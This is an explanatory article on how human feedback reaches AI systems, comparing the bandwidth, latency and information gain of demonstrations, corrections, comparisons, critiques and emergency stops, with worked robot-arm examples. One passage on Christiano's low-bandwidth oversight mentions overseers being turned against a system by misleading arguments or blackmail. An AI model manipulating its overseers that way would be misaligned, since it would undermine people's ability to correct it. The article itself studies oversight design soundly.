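# The bandwidth and timing of human oversight channels across AI settings

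## Oversight channels: what people tell AI systems, and when

An oversight channel is a route by which a person's judgement about an AI system's behaviour reaches the system and can change it. People use one when they grab the wheel of a semi-autonomous car, give a film two stars, or stop a coding agent halfway through a job to type a new instruction. Channels differ in bandwidth, which is how much they reveal about what the person wants, per message or per minute of the person's time. They also differ in latency, which is the time between a piece of behaviour and the arrival of feedback on it. They may also differ in whether a message can convey a goal that the system has no means of representing, though this is harder to measure.

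Many of the terms used to compare channels come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from scores for its behaviour.

### The cup and the laptop

When a robot arm carries a full coffee cup across a desk, past an open laptop, its owner wants the cup to stay low, so that a drop does little harm, and away from the laptop. Roboticists have used versions of this task for years. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) gave people an arm that started with the wrong objective and had them push it to correct its behaviour. Separate tasks concerned the cup's tilt, its height above the table, and its path near a laptop.

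At every moment the arm is in some state (the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes some action (the forces it applies). A policy is the rule that determines its next action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one whole carry. For a language model, a trajectory is one full output or one session.

A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour by how well it serves a goal. The owner's reward function, if there is one, is in the owner's head. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) points out that a true reward function may not exist where people judge by taste and contradict themselves. The robot instead has a reward model, an estimate learned from human feedback. In the standard arrangement, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023),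 the system alternates between improving this estimate and adjusting its policy to score well on it.

Robots that must learn from a handful of pushes usually build the reward from features. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that a reward function can depend on. One of the features that Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, tested was the gripper's horizontal distance from a laptop, out to 0.3 metres. Because only horizontal distance counts, a high pass over the laptop is as bad as a low one. With one feature for height and one for closeness to the laptop, the reward of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum:

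R(τ) = w₁ · height(τ) + w₂ · closeness(τ)

Each feature is a total over the whole trajectory, and the weights represent the preference. Invented figures for three routes illustrate this.

| Route | Height | Closeness | Score if w₁ = −1, w₂ = −1 | Score if w₁ = −1, w₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low, straight over the laptop | 2 | 5 | −7 | −2 |
| B: low, around the laptop | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| C: slightly higher, around the laptop | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

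The first pair of weights matches the owner's preferences, and under it B scores higher than A. Under the second pair A and B tie, so a robot with those weights could just as well take the shorter route. If the owner now reports that B was better than A, the first pair explains that choice well and the second explains it poorly.

The system's hypothesis space is the set of reward functions it can consider when it interprets feedback. Here it contains every possible pair of weights. The designer fixes it before the owner touches the robot. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that a designer who picks a class of functions implicitly assumes that some function in it describes what the person wants.

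### The channels and their timing

The owner has several ways to get the preference across, and most have counterparts outside robotics.

| Channel | Arrives | What the person produces | Robotics | Recommender systems | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Before | An example of the wanted behaviour | Guiding the arm by hand through a good carry | Picking a few favourite titles at sign-up | Writing a model answer for training |
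| Correction | During | A change to behaviour under way | Pushing the arm, or taking over by remote control | Pressing "not interested" partway through a feed | Interrupting an agent and redirecting it |
| Rating | After | A mark for one trajectory | A score out of ten for the carry | Stars | Thumbs up or down |
| Comparison | After | A judgement that one trajectory is better than another | Choosing between two recorded carries | Choosing between two suggested lists | Choosing between two answers |
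| Critique | After, sometimes during | A written or spoken statement of what was right or wrong | "Too close to the laptop" | "Fewer crime dramas", typed into a box | Comments on a draft |
| Implicit feedback | During or after | Behaviour not meant as feedback | A wince, or moving the laptop out of the way | Clicks, purchases, time spent watching | Copying an answer, or giving up on the chat |

The timing of feedback involves trade-offs. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, surveyed systems in which people work with agents built on language models, and sorted feedback by whether it comes before, during or after the task. Input before the task can prevent serious errors, but the person has to know and state the requirements up front. Input during the task lets the agent adapt at once, provided that it notifies the person in time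 and the interface responds quickly. Feedback afterwards interrupts nobody and is easy to collect for later training, but it doesn't help with the task already finished.

Real systems mix channels. In *π∗0.6*, the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) trained a robot model on demonstrations, on takeovers by human experts during its own attempts, and on reward feedback about how those attempts went. The robot folded laundry in real homes and made espresso on a professional machine. In *QuickLAP* (2025), the person pushes and speaks at the same time, and the system infers one reward function from both.

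### Bandwidth and latency

The simplest way to measure bandwidth is to count the messages a person could have sent. A comparison between two responses has two possible answers, so it holds at most one bit. A score from one to ten holds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate the capacity of a text of 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words) drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000. Each token can carry about 17.2 bits, so the text can hold roughly 17,600 bits, over 5,000 times the capacity of the ten-point score.

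That figure is a ceiling on what the text could encode. Ye and colleagues note that ordinary language is redundant, so the usable part can be far smaller. A language model also wrote the advice in their experiments, so the figure describes text channels in general, not what a person would take the time to type. A page of "please be more careful" has the same capacity as a page of precise instructions about laptops. Information gain matters more. It is the expected fall in the system's uncertainty about the reward function after a piece of feedback.

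Measuring information per minute rather than per label can change how the channels rank. Clicking on the better of two answers takes a second, but reading them and understanding their subject take much longer. Kaufmann and colleagues say comparisons convey relatively little per label, and note that in language tasks, choosing among more than two answers can spread out the effort of learning the context. They also describe reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve of how well things are going at each moment. This yields a judgement for every time step in about one viewing. Researchers who used it in 2022 called it "one of the highest-bandwidth feedback mechanisms currently available".

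Latency, the delay between a system's action and a person's feedback on it, ranges from almost nothing, for a push on a robot's arm, to weeks, for a star rating of a film watched last month. A demonstration has no latency in this sense, because the system has not yet acted. The delay an owner notices also includes the time the system takes to act on the feedback, and this can differ greatly between robots that receive a push equally quickly. Under conventional control, a pushed arm gives way, then drifts back to its old path as soon as the hand lets go. Bajcsy and colleagues designed their robot to revise its reward estimate and immediately replan the rest of the carrying task, whereas earlier methods of learning from corrections had mostly aimed to improve the next attempt.

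### What the person can see

Every channel also has to carry information to the owner, who can't judge a carry without knowing something about it. Metz and colleagues draw the two flows separately, with human feedback going to the agent and the agent's outputs, along with any explanations of them, going to the human. A faithful account of what a model is doing tends to be hard to follow, and simplifying it leaves things out. Even the camera angle can be a problem in the cup example. An owner who compares two recordings filmed from the side may be unable to tell whether the arm passed over the laptop or behind it, in which case even an honest answer will contain no information about the laptop.

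Current coding agents send people far more text than people send them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and each turn produced about 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four turns. Users who appeared to be experts at the task got about 3,200 words per prompt, while novices got about 600. Most people probably don't read all of this output.

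Users also change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 percent of work steps to about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

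Since 2018, AI alignment researchers have used "high bandwidth oversight" and "low bandwidth oversight" to describe the range of inputs an overseer can take in. The terms belong to the debate over iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal to train an AI on the judgements of an overseer who answers hard questions with help from many AI assistants. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who may study any input for between fifteen minutes and a day. A low-bandwidth overseer accepts only inputs from a limited set. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, those sizes correspond to phrases of two words and about seven words.

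The limit is a security measure. Some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, might turn the overseer against the system's purpose, and a very short message leaves little room for one. But the limit also prevents the overseer from using knowledge that people apply only when they see a whole task at once. Bandwidth as defined at the start measures the opposite flow, from the person to the system. An owner who watches an entire carry with full attention and then presses "thumbs down" is a high-bandwidth overseer in the 2018 sense, but has sent only one bit.

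### Evaluating, instructing and describing

Two messages of the same size can serve different purposes. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and classified human feedback along nine dimensions, the first of which is intent. People may intend their feedback to evaluate, instruct or describe, and sometimes they give it without any intent.

Suppose a robot carries a drink over its owner's keyboard. If the owner rates the carry two out of ten, that is evaluation. The robot learns that this trajectory was poor but has to work out what a better one would look like. If the owner pushes the arm sideways or guides it through the whole route by hand, that is instruction. It shows the robot better behaviour without explaining why it is better. "Keep drinks away from electronics" is a description. It applies to features of behaviour rather than particular instances, so it also covers carries that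 have never happened, including ones past a tablet or a phone. The owner might also wince unintentionally as the cup crosses the keyboard, and a robot with a camera could treat that as evidence.

A later study, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), gives each intent an absolute and a relative form. For evaluation these are ratings and comparisons, and for instruction they are demonstrations and corrections. The relative form of a description is a statement that one feature matters more than another. Other surveys classify feedback differently. Zou and colleagues group instructions, demonstrations and critiques as "guidance" and put corrections in a separate class. The meaning of "critique" also varies. In much of the reinforcement-learning literature, including work by Metz and colleagues, it can mean a bare mark of good or bad, while people who work with language models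 usually mean a written comment, which can evaluate, instruct and describe in a single sentence.

In 2024, Metz and colleagues found that simple evaluation, especially comparison, dominated the training of language models. In 2026, Ye and colleagues built a system that trains on the evaluator's written advice, which the usual method would reduce to a score.

### Choosing a goal and adding one

So far the robot has had a feature for closeness to the laptop, and the owner's task has been to get its weight right. If we remove that feature, the reward depends on height alone. Routes A and B have the same height, so they get the same score whatever the weight on height. However many times the owner says that B is better, no weight explains the answers better than any other, so the robot learns nothing from them.

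With routes A and C it does even worse. The owner prefers C because it avoids the laptop. But C is also slightly higher, and height is the only difference the robot can detect. The robot would naturally infer that the owner likes the cup high, which is the opposite of the truth.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same failure with a physical push. A person shoves a robot arm to make it keep its distance from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it detects that the shove also changed its distance from the table, so it learns to move closer to the table. This is called misspecification, which means that what the person wants lies outside the robot's hypothesis space.

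The gap is easy to see when features are hand-picked. A neural network that scores raw camera images or text has no list of features to inspect, and its hypothesis space is far larger. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues argued in 2018 that the problem remains even with richer models, since any model will fail to capture the motive behind some human actions. How often this happens in a large language model is less clear. Such a model has words for nearly everything an owner might care about, but that does not guarantee that the reward model's score depends on all of those things.

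Whether a channel can help depends on more than its bandwidth in bits. "You went over the laptop" is a short message that names the missing feature, but a robot whose reward is a function of height cannot use it until somebody connects the words to the robot's sensor readings. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had a person make that connection by moving the robot's arm. When the person's push fitted none of the features the robot knew, it asked for help. The person then moved the arm outwards from above the laptop several times, in different directions, stopping each time at a comfortable distance. The robot learned a new feature from these movements, then used the original push to set the feature's weight.

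## Measuring how much feedback says about a goal

To measure what a push or a thumbs-down reveals about a goal, researchers need a model of how goals lead people to push or press. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offered one model for every channel. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never consciously compared them. Options that score higher under her reward function are exponentially more likely:

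P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here r is the reward function, c is the option she picks, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The grounding function ψ converts each option into the trajectory it stands for, because reward functions score trajectories and an option such as a shove or a sentence isn't one. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably her choices follow the reward function.

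| Channel | What the person chooses from | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push she could have given at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position, with its endpoints fixed |
| Emergency stop | Pressing the button, or leaving the robot alone | Press: the path so far, then standing still. No press: the planned path |

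On this model, a person who watches a robot and does nothing has also made a choice, which the robot can take as evidence that its plan was acceptable. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) treat the same button differently, letting the person see the planned path and choose when to stop it. Over a path of 100 steps, a choice between pressing and not pressing carries at most one bit, while a choice among 101 stopping points carries up to 6.7. The extra information comes entirely from the timing, so slow reactions can distort it.

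People rarely say what they were choosing between, so the designer has to guess the set of options. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. Suppose an owner gives a robot arm a small push because she can't reach any further. If the robot assumes she could have pushed the arm anywhere, it will conclude that she wanted a small change.

The model also applies to sentences. "Do not go into the water" covers every path that stays dry, including the one where the robot never moves. The robot can rule out that reading if it considers what else its owner could have said, because an owner who wanted it to stay put would have said so.

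### How reliable the person is

At β = 0, the person picks at random, so her feedback gives no information about the goal. When β is large, she picks the best option almost every time. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Much of the earlier work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for every kind of feedback.

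Ghosal and colleagues tested whether this matters, using simulated grid worlds with 1,000 candidate reward functions. They first ran a calibration phase, in which the person gave feedback according to a reward function already given to the system. Five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions were enough to fit β. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted value gave much better reward estimates than the default of 1.

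It also mattered whether the assumed β was too high or too low. If it is too high, the robot treats the person's mistakes as strong evidence about her goal. The probability of a mistaken choice under her true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the robot confidently rejects that function. An assumed β that is too low mostly leaves the robot unsure for longer. Fitting β also helped when people's errors followed systematic biases, which the model doesn't describe, and it helped in a study with real people.

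### Information gain

Once every choice has a probability, the robot can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and work out a question's information gain in advance. If b(r) is the robot's current belief in each reward function, and P(c) is the chance of answer c averaged over those beliefs, then:

IG = Σᵣ b(r) Σ_c P(c | r) · log₂ [P(c | r) / P(c)]

An equivalent form is easier to read:

IG = H(answer) − H(answer | goal)

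H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her goal, which comes from noise in her answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses the difference between the two terms, called information gain, to choose questions. An older method, volume removal, could lead the robot to ask about two trajectories that the person considered equally good. Information gain scores such a question low because her answer would be essentially random, so the second term cancels most of the first.

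In the earlier coffee-cup example, route A goes over the laptop, B goes around it, and C goes around it but slightly higher. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions equally likely. Under one, the owner minds both height and closeness to the laptop, and the routes score −7, −2 and −3. Under the other, she minds only height, and they score −2, −2 and −3. The table gives the information gain, in bits, from asking her to compare each pair of routes.

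| Question | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| A or C? | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| B or C? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking the owner to choose between B and C is useless at every β, because both reward functions put B one point ahead and the robot expects the same answers under either. At β = 1 her reply has an entropy of 0.84 bits, but none of that is information about the laptop. Asking about A and C is best when the owner is reliable, because the two reward functions rank them in opposite orders. A and B tie under the height-only reward function, so under that function she would pick B half the time by chance, which limits how much the robot can learn from her answer.

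The robot can gain information without getting closer to the owner's goal. If she actually objects to the cup passing over her cat, both reward functions are wrong, but the robot can still become more confident in one of them.

### Counting comparisons

A comparison carries its full one bit only if labellers never make mistakes. Suppose two people label the same pairs of answers and agree 73 percent of the time. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

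p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p ≈ 0.839, so each reply is right about 84 percent of the time. A reply this noisy carries 1 − H(p) ≈ 0.36 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Picking one goal out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. A perfect labeller could do it in 10 comparisons. If each comparison gives 0.36 bits, it takes at least 28 comparisons.

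The count of 28 questions is optimistic. It holds only if somebody can find pairs of answers that split the remaining goals into two equally likely halves every time, and if the right goal is among the 1,000. Labellers also have to be equally reliable on every question, although the choice model implies that they do worse when two answers are close. Even then, 28 is a theoretical minimum, and a real series of questions would need more before anyone could trust the result.

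The assumption that labellers make errors independently is probably the weakest. If both labellers overrate long answers, they will often be wrong together, and 73 percent agreement then implies that each is right less than 84 percent of the time. Hiring more labellers with the same bias doesn't remove the errors it causes.

A ranking can carry more information than a single comparison. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, so a full ranking of them carries at most log₂ 24 bits, or about 4.6. It determines the results of all six pairwise comparisons but carries fewer than six bits, because some results follow from others. If the first answer beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must also beat the third.

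### Bits that have nothing to do with the goal

Longer messages can carry far more bits, but most of those bits may be unrelated to the goal. Suppose an owner guides a seven-jointed arm through a ten-second carry, and the robot records each joint 100 times a second at 16 bits a reading. The recording takes up 112,000 bits, most of which describe the build of the arm, the way people move, and the tremor in the owner's hand. If the robot began with 1,000 equally likely goals, the carry can supply at most about 10 bits about the right one, because that was the robot's initial uncertainty. It will usually supply fewer, since several goals may require the same route.

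Feedback also gives no evidence about a feature that all the options share. Jeon and colleagues use the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, whose reward depends on staying off the rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching a destination. If both paths in a comparison end at the destination, the person's answer gives no evidence about how much the destination matters. A push halfway across gives none either, because every path it could produce ends in the same place. A demonstration does give evidence about the destination, because the person could have led the robot somewhere else.

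### Bits per minute

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that questions take people time and effort to answer, and Jeon and colleagues note that a robot can account for this when it decides what to ask. If two answers take two minutes to read, the noisy comparison above yields 0.18 bits a minute, and a perfect one yields 0.5. If four answers take four minutes to read and ranking them takes no extra time, a perfect ranking yields 1.15 bits a minute.

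*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, which suggests a rough upper limit on how much feedback a person can send. One example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word and about one bit a character, that is 10 bits a second. English carries so little information per character because it is very predictable, and typists slow down sharply when the characters are random. The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task, so it treats how hard the typist hits the keys as noise.

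The estimate is accurate to within a factor of about five. Their table of activities runs from 4.9 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It lists speech at 39 and listening at 13, presumably because the underlying studies allowed for redundancy differently. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) summarised comments by the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, who called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. A hand on a robot's arm may also convey information at a higher rate, because people adjust their grip and balance without thinking. Most of those adjustments probably carry little information about the goal.

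Typing conveys at most 10 bits a second, or 600 bits a minute, which is over 3,000 times the yield of the noisy comparison. Ye and colleagues' text of 1,024 tokens could hold up to 17,600 bits, but ordinary English holds much less, at one bit a character or five bits a word. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, the text has some 770 words and fewer than 4,000 bits. A fast typist would need more than six minutes to copy it, and someone who had to think of the criticism first would need longer.

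### One reward at the end of a long episode

A language model may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single score. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, argued that such a score provides a constant number of bits of information, however long the episode is. The argument covers policy-gradient methods, which train a model by making high-scoring outputs more likely.

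In the simplest of these methods, each update multiplies a direction by an advantage. The direction is the change to the model's weights that would make this particular output more likely, and the advantage is a single number for how much better than expected the output scored. The direction depends on the model and its output but not on the reward function, so any information the update contains about the reward function must come through the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, that is at most log₂ B bits, regardless of the output's length. For a right-or-wrong mark, the limit is about one bit.

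Thinking Machines used this to estimate how much information models had to absorb over whole training runs. One of its own runs, with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, supplied roughly 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts, or about 5.3 million bits. Both figures are small compared with the billions of weights in the models. The researchers also found that training some 3 million added weights worked as well as training all 8 billion in the original model. This result fits the estimates, but it doesn't measure how many bits the model took in.

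The rewards in these runs came from automatic checks of the answers, but the same limit would apply to a person who presses thumbs up at the end of a session. Feedback can also provide less information than the limit allows. For example, a model that never succeeds gets the same mark every time and learns nothing. Other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as those that train a model to predict what it will observe, could extract more information from each episode.

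Grading every token removes the limit, because the number of bits can then grow with the length of the output. In October 2025, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* described a method in which a teacher model grades each token that a student model writes. The researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the model it had started from. The copy caught up in 7 to 10 times fewer update steps. This large saving was still much smaller than the increase in the number of grades, which suggests that many of the grades were redundant. The teacher had also already found a strategy that worked, which is the slow part of the learning.

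*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning works well on language models even though a single success-or-failure mark may follow hundreds of thousands of tokens. Part of the answer is probably that a few bits can improve a model a lot when it can already produce good strategies and only has to favour them. The bits in Thinking Machines' proof pick out one reward function from a set of possible ones. The count doesn't cover how that set came to contain the right one.

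### Does human bandwidth limit alignment?

If people can send only so many bits, there may be a limit to how well any system can learn what they want. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, tries to prove one. A person turns what she wants into a judgement, then turns the judgement into a signal, and the narrower of these two stages sets the capacity C. Suppose there are M equally likely goals and acting on the wrong one costs at least L. With C in bits, the system's expected loss is then at least:

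L · (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

With 1,000 goals, a capacity of 0.36 bits and a cost of 1, the floor is 0.86. The formula doesn't include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't get a system below that floor.

The number of labels is missing because of how Cao sets up the problem. The system receives one message about one goal and then acts, and the next message concerns a new goal, drawn afresh. Nobody could pick one goal out of 1,000 from a single comparison, so the floor is correct but unsurprising. Most owners want roughly the same thing on Tuesday as they did on Monday. When n independent messages concern the same goal, they can supply up to n × C bits between them, and this floor falls to zero at 25 comparisons. (That is slightly below the earlier 28 because the inequality gives away one bit.)

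A version of Cao's conclusion would hold if the person kept making the same mistakes. If she forms her judgement once and it leaves something out, every later message will leave it out too, and no number of messages can convey more than the judgement contains. Much the same is true of labellers who all like long answers. But Cao's model assumes a new, independent judgement for each message, so the proof doesn't cover repeated mistakes. Cao doesn't measure anyone's capacity, and lists that as future work.

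Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, starts from limits on memory. An agent with little memory can't tell certain histories apart, so it lumps them together. Nixon counts the classes of history that a sender and a receiver can each distinguish, and derives a critical rate:

critical rate = log₂(sender's classes) − log₂(receiver's classes)

In one small simulated environment, an agent with 16 memory states distinguished 781 classes and an agent with one memory state distinguished 289. The critical rate was therefore about 1.4 bits per step. Below that rate, no code can convey all of the sender's intentions. This calculation assumes that the agents meet every class equally often. With more structured behaviour, the rate Nixon calculated fell by a factor of up to 19.

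Nixon applies the theory to training on human feedback. The critical rate is defined for messages from the AI to the person, but comparisons go from the person to the AI, so the rate does not show that one bit per comparison is too slow. The theorem has more to do with whether an overseer can follow what an AI system is doing. Nixon acknowledges that it does not yet give a number for any real model and any real person, because nobody can estimate how many classes each of them distinguishes.

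## Which feedback narrows down a goal fastest when the options are known

When the robot's hypothesis space includes the owner's true reward function, no single feedback channel is always the fastest way to find it. A demonstration usually narrows down the possible reward functions most per message, if the owner can demonstrate well. Comparisons do better when she makes a lot of mistakes, and in theory also when she is willing to answer an unlimited number of comparisons.

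### Cutting down the possible goals

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry to compare four channels. The robot knows which features matter and has to learn their weights. If the person never makes mistakes, each preference for one trajectory over another rules out all the weights that would score them the other way round. With two features, each pair of weights is a point on a disc, and each preference cuts the disc along a straight line through the centre and removes everything on one side. The remaining area measures the ambiguity. With more features, the disc becomes a ball and the area becomes a volume.

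In the coffee-cup example, the owner prefers route B (around the laptop) to route C (the same but slightly higher), and C to route A (over the laptop).

| What the owner does | What the robot learns | Share of the disc left |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, A against B | B beats A | 50% |
| One demonstration, along B | B beats A and C | 25% |
| Three comparisons, covering every pair | B beats C, and C beats A | 22% |

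The demonstration gives the robot the same information as two comparisons, B over A and B over C, because the owner could have shown A or C instead. But B is her favourite, so she will demonstrate it every time, and more demonstrations won't show which of the other two she prefers. A comparison between A and C reveals that preference and rules out the weights under which one unit of height matters more than five units of closeness to the laptop.

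Larian and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world. With five randomly chosen pieces of feedback from each channel, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the least, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

The order changes because the channels differ in which trajectories they can compare. A demonstration gives a lot of information at once by ranking the best trajectory above every alternative from the same starting point, but it never ranks two bad trajectories. A correction can rank any two trajectories that share a starting point. A comparison can rank any two trajectories, so a complete set of comparisons includes all the information the other channels could provide. An emergency stop only compares a trajectory with a shortened version of itself,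 so it gives no information about features the trajectory never encounters.

The change of order may matter little in practice. When the researchers varied the number of messages from 1 to 20, demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every number, and the first demonstration removed most of it. Comparisons came close to demonstrations from about 15 messages onwards but didn't overtake them. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much more ambiguity left. The proof that comparisons eventually leave less ambiguity than the other channel also assumes that at least one comparison adds information the other channel's feedback doesn't already imply. Without that assumption, the two could tie.

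These counts are per message rather than per minute, and the questions were chosen at random. A robot that chose its comparisons by information gain would need fewer.

### What one environment cannot reveal

Some ambiguity remains however much feedback the person gives. If a desk is so narrow that every route passes the laptop at the same distance, the owner can compare, correct and demonstrate all day, and the robot will learn that she likes the cup low but not how far she wants it from the laptop. Half the disc of possible goals still fits her feedback. If the robot then moves to a wider desk, it may carry the cup straight over the keyboard.

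Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. For each environment, they collect the differences in features between every two possible trajectories. If a second environment contains a kind of difference that the first lacks, then some wrong reward function fits all the feedback anyone could give in the first environment and fails in the second. The proof constructs such a function by adding to the true weights a large amount in a direction in which no pair of trajectories in the first environment differs. This changes no rankings in the first environment but flips at least one in the second.

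To see how much the layout matters, the researchers sampled 200 layouts of a two-by-three grid and gave the robot every optimal demonstration in each. The demonstrations narrowed the possible weights to a thin slice of the disc in some layouts but left a large part of it possible in others. Even when two layouts have the same features and the same true goal, everything the robot learns in one can carry over to the other, while not everything it learns in the second carries over to the first.

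This suggests that a person with limited time should spread her feedback over well-chosen environments. The researchers tested this with an algorithm that first picks the environments that reveal the most new differences, then the feedback to give in each. They measured regret, which is how much reward the robot loses by acting on what it has learned instead of on the true goal. Regret was zero or close to it in environments the robot had never seen. The same number of messages spread at random over the same environments led to higher regret. On average, the algorithm needed 4.9 environments for demonstrations, 6.9 each for corrections and comparisons, and 8.9 for emergency stops. However, the algorithm has an advantage over any real owner because it knows the true weights exactly.

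Random feedback also produced an exception to the usual order in a grid world with lava, where emergency stops led to lower regret than comparisons. Stepping on lava was by far the worst thing the robot could do, and the stops came just before it did so. Two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so most comparisons were about something less important. A generally weak channel can therefore do well if people naturally use it at the moments that matter most.

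### When the person makes mistakes

The geometry assumes a person who never errs. Ghosal and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that the best channel depends on her rationality coefficient, β, which measures how reliable her feedback is. Their simulated robot moved around a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, and the reward depended on the colours it stepped on. For each value of β, they calculated the information gain of the best available demonstration, comparison and emergency stop. Demonstrations gave the most information when the person was reliable, and comparisons gave more than demonstrations when she was error-prone, even though β was always the same across the three channels.

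This is because a demonstrator can go wrong in many ways, most of them uninformative. The following example is simplified from one that Ghosal and colleagues use. A robot is considering four goals, in two opposed pairs, and the owner can choose among 20 routes. Each goal has one route that scores 1 under it, −1 under its opposite and 0 under the other two. The remaining 16 routes score 0 under every goal. The table gives the information gain in bits.

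| Channel | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: any of the 20 routes | 0.08 | 1.70 |
| Comparison: the two routes of one opposed pair | 0.24 | 0.50 |

At β = 1, the owner demonstrates one of the 16 neutral routes about three-quarters of the time, and the robot learns nothing from it. A comparison doesn't include those routes. At β = 5, she nearly always demonstrates the route that fits her goal, so the robot can tell which of the four goals is hers. A comparison can't do that because it covers only two routes, and half the time neither fits her goal.

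The cup example shows how much worse it is for the robot to overestimate β than to underestimate it. Suppose the owner minds both height and closeness to the laptop, but the robot thinks she may mind only height and keeps asking her to choose between A and B. The table shows how many bits of evidence for her true goal each answer adds on average.

| | Robot assumes β = 0.25 | Robot assumes β = 1 |
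|---|---|---|
| Owner's β is really 0.25 | +0.23 | −0.62 |
| Owner's β is really 1 | +0.62 | +0.94 |

A robot that assumes too low a β learns about a third more slowly than it could, but one that assumes too high a β grows surer of the wrong goal as it asks more questions. For example, an owner with a β of 0.25 picks the worse route 22 percent of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 treats each of these mistakes as 75-to-1 evidence against her true goal, and each correct answer as only about 2-to-1 evidence for it. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't measure β to guess low.

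A wrong β can also lead the robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, the person was very poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very good at comparisons (β = 10). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both did not take advantage of the comparisons. This finding suggests that the popular method of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons does not suit everyone.

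Ghosal and colleagues tried this on seven people. Each participant was given five lists assigning points to colours, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each list. The researchers made demonstrating hard on purpose. The marker moved six steps a second and kept going in its last direction if the participant didn't press a key in time. Comparisons had no time limit, and participants could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

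For each list, the researchers estimated β from a participant's feedback on the other four, then compared the results with assuming β = 1. Using the estimate improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped even more when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. Each person contributed five of the 35 trials, so the trials aren't fully independent and the p-values probably overstate the evidence. The study supports measuring β separately for each channel. It provides less evidence about whether comparisons are generally easier for people, because the researchers designed the controls to create the difference in difficulty.

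### What unlimited feedback leaves open

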